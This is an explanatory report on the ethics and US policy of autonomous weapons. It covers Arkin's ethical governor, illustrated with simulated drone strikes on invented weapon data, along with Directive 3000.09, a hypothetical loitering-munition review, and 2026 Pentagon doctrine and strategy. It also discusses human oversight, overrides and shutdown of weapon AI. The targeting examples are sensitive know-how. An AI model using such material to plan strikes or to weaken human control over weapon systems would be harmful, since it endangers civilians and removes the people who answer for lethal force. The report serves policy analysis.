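The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. In one mission, the drone found an enemy convoy inside a kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control program proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so only the governor restrained it. In a real system, Arkin would want the control program to follow ethical constraints too.

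The convoy is clearly identified and inside the zone, and the obligation to attack enemy convoys applies. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, so the governor moves on to collateral damage. The convoy has a necessity of 2, which permits only low damage. The team assigned these invented values to the weapons:

| Weapon | Chance of stopping a convoy of 2–4 vehicles | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
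|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search begins with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12. Suppose the hospital and the flats are each 1,400 feet from the convoy and the taxi is 800 feet away (distances invented for illustration). The bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to stop it, and the governor compares possible impact points.

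| Impact point | Distance to hospital | Distance to flats | Distance to taxi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft west of the convoy | 400 ft | 1,720 ft | 1,281 ft | Forbidden, because the bomb would damage the hospital |
| On the convoy | 1,400 ft | 1,400 ft | 800 ft | Both buildings stand, but their occupants are within 2,000 ft, so the damage is too high |
| 700 ft east and 700 ft south of the convoy | 2,214 ft | 2,214 ft | 707 ft | Only the taxi is within 2,000 ft, so the damage is low and the governor permits the attack |

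The taxi is within the 2,000-foot radius of every possible impact point, because the bomb must land within 1,000 feet of the convoy and the taxi is at most 800 feet beyond it. The team's simulation had the same result. The governor selected a release point that left both buildings undamaged, even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

The Hellfire would have spared the people in the taxi, since its radius of harm to non-combatants is only 20 feet. But the algorithm moves to a less effective weapon only when the current one fails, and the GBU-12 had passed. It therefore finds the least harmful place to drop the first acceptable bomb, even if another weapon would do less harm. If the convoy's necessity had been 1, the governor would have rejected the bomb and moved on to the Hellfire.

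An engineer could easily change the search to compare all the weapons, but deciding which one it should choose is harder. Four Hellfires, each with an independent 20% chance of stopping the convoy, would together stop it about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90% for one bomb. Somebody has to decide whether the extra 31 percentage points in the chance of success justify killing the people in the taxi.

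In another simulated mission, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Arkin took the idea from a 2006 news story in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban at a funeral. People made the right decision in that case, so it does not show a robot doing better. The rule also protects the cemetery rather than the funeral, so it would not have applied if the same mourners had gathered in an open field.

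### Can sensors supply the facts?

The governor depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. If the perception software labels a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the farmer can be killed even if every later step works perfectly. Arkin's team describe accurate identification as a major assumption of their research, and in 2014 Arkin still listed fully automated recognition of combatants as an open problem.

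He also listed the recognition of people who are wounded or surrendering. One of his examples is a recording in which an American helicopter crew hear that a man is wounded and then kill him. The governor has a rule that reclassifies a wounded or surrendering enemy as a non-combatant and directs friendly forces to take him prisoner. The crew already knew the man was wounded, but the software would have to recognise this before it could apply the rule.

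Arkin's main reply is that a robot can wait when it is uncertain. It can move closer or use other tactics to learn more, at a risk to itself that no commander would ask of a soldier. This is a good answer only when the software detects its own uncertainty. If fighters are rare, the software can easily assign high confidence to a wrong identification.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in a street are fighters, and the software classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It will label 9 or 10 fighters as combatants, but also about 50 civilians, so more than four in five of the people it labels as combatants will be civilians. If the software reported 95% certainty for each of them, that figure would be far too high, and all of them would meet a threshold of 0.9. The software can't calculate the right certainty without an estimate of how rare fighters are in that street.

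Arkin therefore wants to limit armed robots to special tasks such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers in wars between states, not against insurgents, with leaflets or similar warnings to keep civilians away. These limits make the sensing problem easier, but they weaken the case for the robots. Arkin's main evidence of soldiers' misconduct comes from Iraq, where troops were fighting insurgents among civilians, and he would not use the robots in that kind of war.

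### Proportionality as a table

The ban on excessive harm is harder to express as a logical condition than the ban on attacking hospitals, as the mortar on the roof showed. The governor's table is a more detailed version of the casualty limit that a commander might set in advance, and the people who fill in the table still make the proportionality judgment.

Their limits may also be unlawful. At level 5, the table permits "high" collateral damage with no upper bound, while the law forbids excessive harm however important the target is. Even with more levels, the team would still have to decide how many deaths each one allows.

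Arkin reads the US Army's test of proportionality as plainly utilitarian, which suggests that software could at least compare the quantities. But he lists assessing military necessity in the field and choosing the least harmful suitable attack among the unsolved problems. A better defence of the table is that soldiers have no formula either. A lawyer can read the table before the mission and object to it, and the robot will apply the same limits in its tenth hour as in its first. This is an advantage while the situation stays as the commander expected. If a convoy rated 2 turns out to be carrying rockets about to be fired at a city, the rating is wrong, and the robot cannot judge that for itself.

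### A veto that people can overrule

Another objection is that the governor can only veto plans, not improve them, and that its written rules do not improve with experience, unlike the hybrid of rules and learning that Lin and colleagues favoured. This is only partly fair, since the governor can change the weapon and the release point, and can request another plan from the planning software. The adaptor also changes the robot's behaviour after an error, but it does so by removing weapons, so the robot does not learn to recognise situations it missed, such as a funeral in a field.

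This rigidity is an advantage in a weapon, because a robot that can only become more restrained avoids much of the ICRC's objection to weapons that keep learning after their legal review. Arkin hoped to go further, and he names how to adapt the ethical rules themselves as a problem still to solve.

The people in charge, however, can loosen limits that the robot cannot. Before a mission, they draw the kill zones, rate the targets, choose the obligations and set τ. Lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.7 would let the robot attack on much weaker evidence without changing any of the laws in its long-term store. During the mission, two people can order an attack that the governor has refused. Arkin wants robots to have a right to refuse unethical orders, but this override means that their refusal is not final.

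He replies that an override leaves a record. Two people have put their names to it after reading the reason for the refusal, and lawyers will see the message. He hopes this will discourage illegal attacks, and it probably would in an army whose lawyers follow up such messages. The record would do little where senior officers want the attack and control the investigation. It also documents the override better than the planning. A generous rating or a low threshold looks like ordinary preparation, and the governor will approve the resulting attacks without issuing a warning.

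### The undecidability argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) raise a mathematical objection in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. They describe a situation in which one choice is clearly right and the robot has all the relevant information, and prove that no program can always find that choice.

In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch, along with its source code. The software might be sound, or some rare input might make it send a trolley into a group of workers. A robot must release the engineer if the software is safe and detain her if it is not. To choose correctly every time, the robot would need to be able to determine, for every possible program, whether it could ever carry out a particular harmful instruction.

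The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. If a program T could always do this correctly, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the code of any program and uses T to predict whether that program will finish when given its own code. D then does the opposite, running forever if T predicts that the program will finish and stopping if T predicts that it will run forever. When D is given its own code, it finishes only if T predicted that it would run forever, and runs forever only if T predicted that it would finish. T is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

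Englert and colleagues then turn the halting problem into the switch problem. For any program B and any input y, one can write switch software that receives a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps, and sends the trolley at the workers only if B has finished by then. A long enough signal will cause the accident if and only if B eventually finishes. A robot that could always determine whether switch software was dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This holds even though the switch software always finishes quickly.

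In the military version, drones land on self-driving vehicles and inspect the autopilot programs. A drone must use deadly force if and only if terrorists have tampered with the program. By the same proof, any such drone will sometimes make the wrong decision or never reach a decision.

The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on the governor. The governor checks a finite list of conditions against a finite list of facts, which a computer can always finish, so it does not have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The theorem also does not show that failures would be common. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human would do better. Arkin claims only that robots could outperform soldiers, so a proof that robots cannot be perfect does not refute him.

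The result matters more to the people who approve weapon software, because no general method can detect every hidden fault in every program. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Manufacturers can do this by writing software simple enough to prove correct. The researchers also warn that a government could use the theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable error. They would prefer that nobody develop such weapons, but the theorem is weak support for a ban on weapons in particular, since it applies equally to railway switches.

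### What ran and what did not

Arkin told the Army in 2009 that the project had met all its goals. By then his team had working prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor, all in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for planning and simulating robot missions. In the published demonstrations of the governor, the drone, the convoy and the people in the taxi were all simulated, and the weapon data were invented. The demonstrations show that the software can apply its rules to the facts it receives, but they do not test whether a robot could gather those facts in a battle or whether it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

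The final report states that its views are not official Army policy. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design and that researchers in his position get "little or no feedback". In 2014 he still described the architecture as a proof of concept tested in simulated missions, and he favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons over a ban. No armed force has publicly reported installing the governor in a weapon.

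## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012, three years after Arkin reported to the Army. It governs how the armed services design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. The directive leaves it to people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and it doesn't require anything like Arkin's ethical governor, which was meant to make the machine itself refuse an unlawful attack.

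The directive's stated purpose is to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. These are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and they include collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 text also guards against outsiders taking control of a weapon.

A directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite. This one matters more than most because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted in 2016, no statute governed these weapons, so the directive was national policy in practice. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to the service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The secretary must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous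 weapons that the United States has approved and deployed.

The US Department of Defense replaced the directive's text on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the drafting group in 2012, called this the first major update. In the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core had not changed, but that new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment had made a revision necessary.

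### Judgment, limits and tests

Both versions of the directive set the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper quoted in the *Defense Primer*, the US government defended the vagueness of "appropriate" by arguing that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

Other requirements make the phrase more specific. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The services must train operators in the weapon's limits, including those that arise when an enemy interferes with it, and certify that they have done so.

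Any AI in the weapon must also follow five principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "governable" principle comes closest to building restraint into the machine, since it requires that the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can switch it off if it does not behave as intended. None of the five requires a machine to assess whether an attack is right.

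Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which may appear only when a complex system operates in a complex setting. Lin and colleagues raised this concern in 2008. Changes made after the first round of operational tests must be tested too, including, according to the Congressional Research Service, changes through machine learning. A weapon that keeps learning after activation would therefore be very hard to field, though the directive doesn't forbid it, because testers would have to repeat their work as the weapon changed. The ICRC considers such weapons probably unlawful.

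A weapon can pass these tests and still make mistakes. Under the 2023 text, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", since the only way to remove the risk would be never to attack. The text sets no figure for what is acceptable, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing research on minimum thresholds. Proving that a weapon meets a strict threshold would be expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 100 goes wrong, testers would need about 300 attacks in a row without an error, and the result would hold only for the conditions they had tested.

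### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category. The 2023 directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to choose targets themselves;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones;
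- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

The ship's defence gun falls under the second exemption. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary tests and legal reviews. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon office that handles the reviews, told reporters that other policies already govern cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

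Most of the changes between the two versions are small, but several affect which weapons reach the senior officials and what those officials check.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect crewed platforms and bases; may not select humans as targets | Also protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels; may attack only materiel |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
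| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | Not a separate item in the review | A separate item in the review |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting its own targets | No such rule, but a weapon meant to do this loses its exemption |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Does not mention the legal review, which another paragraph still requires |

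The change on lost communications is a fairly small concession. In 2012 the services could already seek senior approval for a drone that would start choosing targets when its link failed, and they still need that approval. The directive no longer explicitly requires ordinary semi-autonomous drones to be designed so that they cannot start doing this by accident, although the general duty to minimise failures partly covers this.

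Neither version bans a class of weapon. A sentry gun that fires at people by itself, like the one in Korea, does not qualify for the defensive exemption in either text, but the senior officials may still approve it after review. In the 2023 directive's flow chart for programme managers, the only instruction not to develop or field a weapon applies when a review ends without approval. The Congressional Research Service also says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. It adds that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any.

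### A munition goes through the review

Suppose the Army wants to buy the loitering munition that flew over the supply road, limited to ten kilometres of it and forty minutes, and wants the weapon to keep hunting for targets if the enemy jams the link.

The programme office first checks the exemptions. The planner chooses a type of vehicle rather than a particular lorry or convoy, so the munition is autonomous. It attacks with explosives and has no defensive role, so no exemption applies. The designers could avoid the senior review by requiring an operator to choose each lorry through the camera, but the munition would lose the mode that works under jamming.

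The office then submits the design to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. They want to know how the munition will stay within its ten kilometres if the enemy also jams satellite navigation, and what it will do after forty minutes. They check the plans for testing and protection against tampering, and need a preliminary legal review.

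They must also verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, such as the thirty villagers under the canvas. The Army can meet this requirement through the munition's software or through the plan for using it, such as launching only over roads that observers have just checked. Under the directive, officials assess the two together, so they could approve a munition that cannot recognise civilians.

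Development goes ahead, and the testers jam the link, set out decoys and drive civilian lorries along the range. In 200 trials, many of them simulated, the munition attacks a civilian lorry six times. Under the directive, this 3% rate is neither an automatic pass nor an automatic fail. The officials might accept it for an empty desert road behind the front and reject it for a road that refugees use, or they might send the munition back to its designers.

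Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as one of the three officials, who now need evidence instead of plans. Tests must show that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Operators must be trained, somebody must be monitoring for changes in the setting that could cause failures, and the legal review must be complete. If the officials are satisfied, the Army can field the munition.

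A year later, a commander wants to use it against pickup trucks in a town. Both the targets and the setting differ substantially from what the officials approved, so the commander may not simply load a new profile, and the Army must repeat both reviews. A slightly different model of military lorry would probably fall under the old approval, though the text leaves the meaning of "substantially" to judgment.

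In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who would have conducted it. The duties to test the munition, review its legality and allow for human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive, so they still apply after a waiver. But no senior official has to check that the Army has met them before the munition flies. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of a waiver.

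### The charge of a loophole

A review covers only the weapons that somebody submits, and the directive is unclear about who decides whether a review is necessary. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) asked which person or agency makes that decision. It credited the Pentagon with being serious about having policies for these weapons, but called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive requires officials to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, before development and before fielding. It also makes each service responsible for submitting its own weapons, so the service that wants to buy a weapon appears to make the first judgment about whether it needs review.

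The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons gives that organisation some leeway. A crew may fire a homing missile at six enemy tanks in a field and let the missile find them when it arrives. This counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that those six tanks are the only targets in view when the seeker switches on. The missile might have the same software as one that searches a whole valley for tanks. If the tanks drive off during its flight and other vehicles take their place, the missile selects among objects that no person chose, but it remains in the exempt category.

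The Congressional Research Service described a similar puzzle in its 2016 report, which compared an air-to-air missile with a robot soldier. The missile, launched at a hostile group, may have to rule out an airliner in the same airspace. The robot is sent into a village to kill enemy fighters and spare civilians. The report suggested that the main difference might be how reliably we presume each can tell friend from foe.

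The directive partly addresses this by barring regional commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its category without specific approval. Firing the tank missile blindly into a valley would therefore breach policy, even though the hardware allows it. The 2023 revision also created a working group that advises the services, on request, on whether a weapon needs review. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, according to advocates and experts, the flow chart and working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow but had added no major new limits on the weapons.

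This makes it easier to comply with the directive in good faith, but outsiders still can't tell whether anyone has. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon as having gone through the senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any had done so since, and he said he could not comment on individual systems. If no weapon has been reviewed, the services may have built nothing that needed review, or they may have categorised their weapons so as to avoid it. The annual reports that Congress now requires should help its members tell which is true, but the public will learn only what the department or Congress releases.

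### Doubts inside the command

Some senior officers have wanted firmer limits than the directive sets. In July 2017, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of deciding whether to take a human life. He wanted the military to keep its ethical rules of war because he feared releasing robots that people would not know how to control.

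Selva was speaking for himself, and his first point goes beyond the policy, which lets officials approve a weapon that selects human targets. His fear of losing control is closer to the directive's concern with failures. The 2023 revision gave Selva's former post one of the three votes in the senior review, a vote the chairman had held under the 2012 version. An officer who shared Selva's views could now refuse such a weapon, but a successor who disagreed could approve it without any change of policy.

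In 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

By then the Pentagon was speeding up its adoption of AI under a strategy it had issued in January. In April it approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the new edition, but Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document and reported on it in June, in a story carried by NDTV.

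A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions. It then describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The quoted phrase does not specify which actions, so it could cover anything from sending a drone to take a second look at a building to launching a missile. Another passage is clearer about the direction, stating that the speed of future war, together with rivals' advances in AI, may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

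This is the reasoning of the security dilemma. Robert Work said something similar in 2016, but he described it as an unwelcome possibility that depended on what authoritarian rivals did. The doctrine now makes it one of the planning assumptions of the people who choose targets, which gives any rival who reads about it another reason to build such systems.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. It cautions against depending too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting stresses that automation does not replace human thinking, and the doctrine keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

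The new edition also contains more on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon approved it within weeks of announcing an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether it drew on the war with Iran, and a Joint Staff spokesperson described the doctrine as the result of several years' work.

A Pentagon official responded to the story by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That practice would be stricter than the directive requires. The official's statement could be true even if the doctrine envisions something different, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The ship's gun does not necessarily contradict the statement either, since few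 people would now call its fixed procedure AI.

### Ninety days to update the policy

President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update has to account for the rapid evolution of AI, ensure that the systems respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy.

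That policy sets two requirements that can conflict. The Pentagon must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and a service in a hurry could easily regard two rounds of senior approval as one. But the AI it adopts must also be reliable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Taken literally, this is stricter on one point than the 2023 directive, which allows a loitering munition that has lost its link to continue within its limits of time and area, even though nobody can monitor or correct it. An Army lawyer could reply that the memorandum only requires systems to be designed for control, and that the enemy is responsible for jamming.

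The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the standard of appropriate human judgment. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. It also bars suppliers from keeping the power to disable an AI system that the military depends on, which is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the directive would or should change. According to a law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), the update could radically alter the American approach to AI in war. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

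The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. No revised directive has become public, and the 2023 text remains the latest known version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It would have had to notify the defence committees of Congress of any revision, but that notice might not become public either.

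### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services and have powers similar to those of a service. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that he told troops at the Quantico Marine base, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." His argument was about speed, numbers and cost. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, placed the plan in the context of the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. Most of the equipment he had in mind may not be autonomous in the directive's sense, since a cheap drone with a pilot on the ground counts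 as remotely operated.

Hegseth gave the planning to a team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, a former Marine who had been running the Pentagon's unit for buying commercial technology. Accounts differ on how much of the plan needs Congress's approval. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create the command under existing law, although its commander needs Senate confirmation and its buying powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Congress must authorise the command itself by statute.

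MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter of 19 October in which West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, say that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in large numbers. Buyers would learn things from real use that they cannot learn on a test range, as Lin and colleagues pointed out when they described the first-generation problem, but they would also discover some of the errors in combat.

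The 2023 directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the method of purchase, and expressly includes prototypes. A team could therefore enter a new autonomous munition in a competition or an exercise without the second senior review, but would need that review, or a waiver from the deputy secretary, to test the munition in battle.

A one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported on 2 December, sets the timetable. The team was to consult Congress about the new powers by the end of December and to have a nominee for commander ready for the president by 7 January 2027. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not legislate.

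The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost to make. A command with powers like those of a military service could end up developing its own weapons. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit autonomous weapons for senior review. It applies to the other combatant commands mainly as users of weapons built by others, so a revised version would need to settle whether the new command must submit weapons it develops.

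## American reports on military competition in AI

When Hegseth announced his command, he complained that war is changing faster than the Pentagon's procedures. American officials and their advisers had already made this case in a set of ethical principles from 2019, a national commission's report from 2021 and Hegseth's own AI strategy of January 2026. Each time they cited rival powers as the reason to hurry, but the amount of time they were willing to spend on making a system safe changed over those years.

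### Five principles for military AI

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon's leaders, spent 15 months developing ethical principles for military AI. It consulted more than 100 experts, held public sessions at two universities and tested the principles in a classified exercise. It proposed five principles in October 2019.

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* begins its case for ethics with competition from China and Russia. China was spending billions of dollars to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Russia was testing AI systems in live combat. The Board argued that the Pentagon had a duty to keep its technological lead over states that would use AI in ways inconsistent with its values. It said the principles were not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

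The table applies each principle to the loitering munition over the supply road.

| Principle | What the Board proposed | What it would ask of the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, use and outcomes | Named people answer for the design, the purchase and each launch |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Engineers check that the software does not mistake one region's civilian lorries for military ones more often than another's |
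| Traceable | Experts understand the system and can audit its methods, data and design | Investigators can work out why it struck the wrong lorry |
| Reliable | The system has a defined domain of use, and engineers test it there throughout its life | An army that has tested it on desert roads keeps it out of towns, and tests it again after a software update |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or an automatic mechanism can shut it down | It breaks off if it detects civilians or malfunctions, even when nobody can reach it by radio |

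In a supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board divided responsibility into three layers. The first covers the people who design, test and buy a system, and the second covers the commanders who use it. The third applies after the fighting, when military courts can try individuals and the state answers for unlawful acts. The Board also wanted commanders to have "off-ramps", ways to step back from an escalating fight. It suggested copying stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too far. A military version might cap the force a system can use, or require a new authorisation at each stage.

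The Board expected "equitable" to matter more outside combat, for example in promotion software trained on biased records. It avoided the word "fair" because of a Pentagon saying that fights should not be fair.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, in wording that GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* describes as nearly identical to the Board's. He said at the time that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI", according to Fox 5 New York's *DOD adopts 'ethical principles' for Artificial Intelligence*. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objects that phrases such as "appropriate levels of judgment and care" are open to many readings.

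That is a fair criticism of "responsible", which is based on the flexible standard in Directive 3000.09. "Reliable" and "traceable" are more demanding because they require testing a system throughout its life and documenting how it works, which both take time.

### The Commission's case for speed

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

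The NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that the American armed forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period unless they adopted AI faster. The Commission wanted the forces to be ready for AI-enabled war by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure, better-trained staff and quicker purchasing, and to give up weapons unsuited to such a war. It argued that people cannot keep up with drone swarms, missile salvoes or cyber attacks run by machines, and that facing such an enemy without AI would be "an invitation to disaster".

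In its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the Commission concluded that such weapons can be lawful if a person authorises their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. Its best evidence is a study of the war in Afghanistan, which found that about half the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians began with a misidentified target. This supports Arkin's case better than the survey of troops in Iraq does, because it concerns harm to civilians rather than soldiers' attitudes. It shows how much harm better recognition could prevent, but not that software would recognise people better than soldiers do.

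The Commission left the moral reasoning about proportionality to the commander and wanted weapons designed to follow the commander's directions. It argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the remaining steps can be automatic. A weapon that spends a long time over a city may need fresh authorisation more often than one under the sea. But a rule requiring approval for every step might lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which could kill more civilians.

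The supply road is a hard case for this approach. The Commission favoured checkpoints, where feasible, at which a weapon must wait during its mission for a person to review its progress. A munition with such a checkpoint could not attack while the enemy jammed its link, but without one it could hit the villagers.

### Against a ban, for a nuclear pledge

The Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It said that states had not agreed on a definition and could not check compliance, because they would need access at short notice to the code inside each other's weapons. It expected any promises from Russia and China to be empty, so that a treaty would put pressure mainly on countries that obey the law. It also said a treaty could divide the United States from allies who joined.

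The Commission nevertheless said the United States should declare publicly that only a human being can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and should press Russia, China and other nuclear states to do the same. It would allow AI in early warning, where the technology might help to rule out false alarms, but was concerned about systems like the "dead hand" that Russia reportedly once installed to automate the decision to launch.

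Other proposals were meant to prevent accidents between rival forces. An agreement on autonomous systems could set rules of the road, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did for ships. States could build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems to prevent certain kinds of escalation without human involvement. Weapons might also keep tamper-proof records that foreign inspectors could spot-check. The Commission wanted the Pentagon and the energy department to research such verification methods, which might make future limits possible.

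### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) published as a six-page memorandum. In it he orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and says that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. One of the strategy's seven leading projects will develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The forces must have access to suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release.

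Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. The memorandum does not define the word or specify how poor alignment would have to be for waiting to be better.

Hegseth's ranking of the risks does not distinguish between uses of AI. It is easy to defend for software that drafts letters, where a person can correct a mistake, but much harder to defend for software that proposes targets. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended sorting uses of AI by risk, with rapid adoption of mature technology where little could go wrong and more scrutiny elsewhere.

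The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on hiring, contracts and data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. This weakens the Commission's case for trusting American autonomous weapons, which relied largely on the Pentagon's own reviews. Many of these reviews, including those in Directive 3000.09, are required by department policy rather than statute. The memorandum does not say whether the new board can waive them.

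A passage on "Responsible AI" carries the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It contains two main instructions:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses".
- Officials must put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which meant by 8 July 2026.

The second instruction targets suppliers' usage policies. A company could no longer sell the Pentagon a model while forbidding its use in autonomous weapons, because the law of armed conflict does not ban such weapons as a class. The clause does not affect the model's trained refusals, but the instruction on tuning might, depending on how officials read it. The tuning instruction mentions diversity policies and "social ideology". A refusal to help plan a strike isn't obviously either of these, or untruthful,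 though an official who wanted the strike might disagree.

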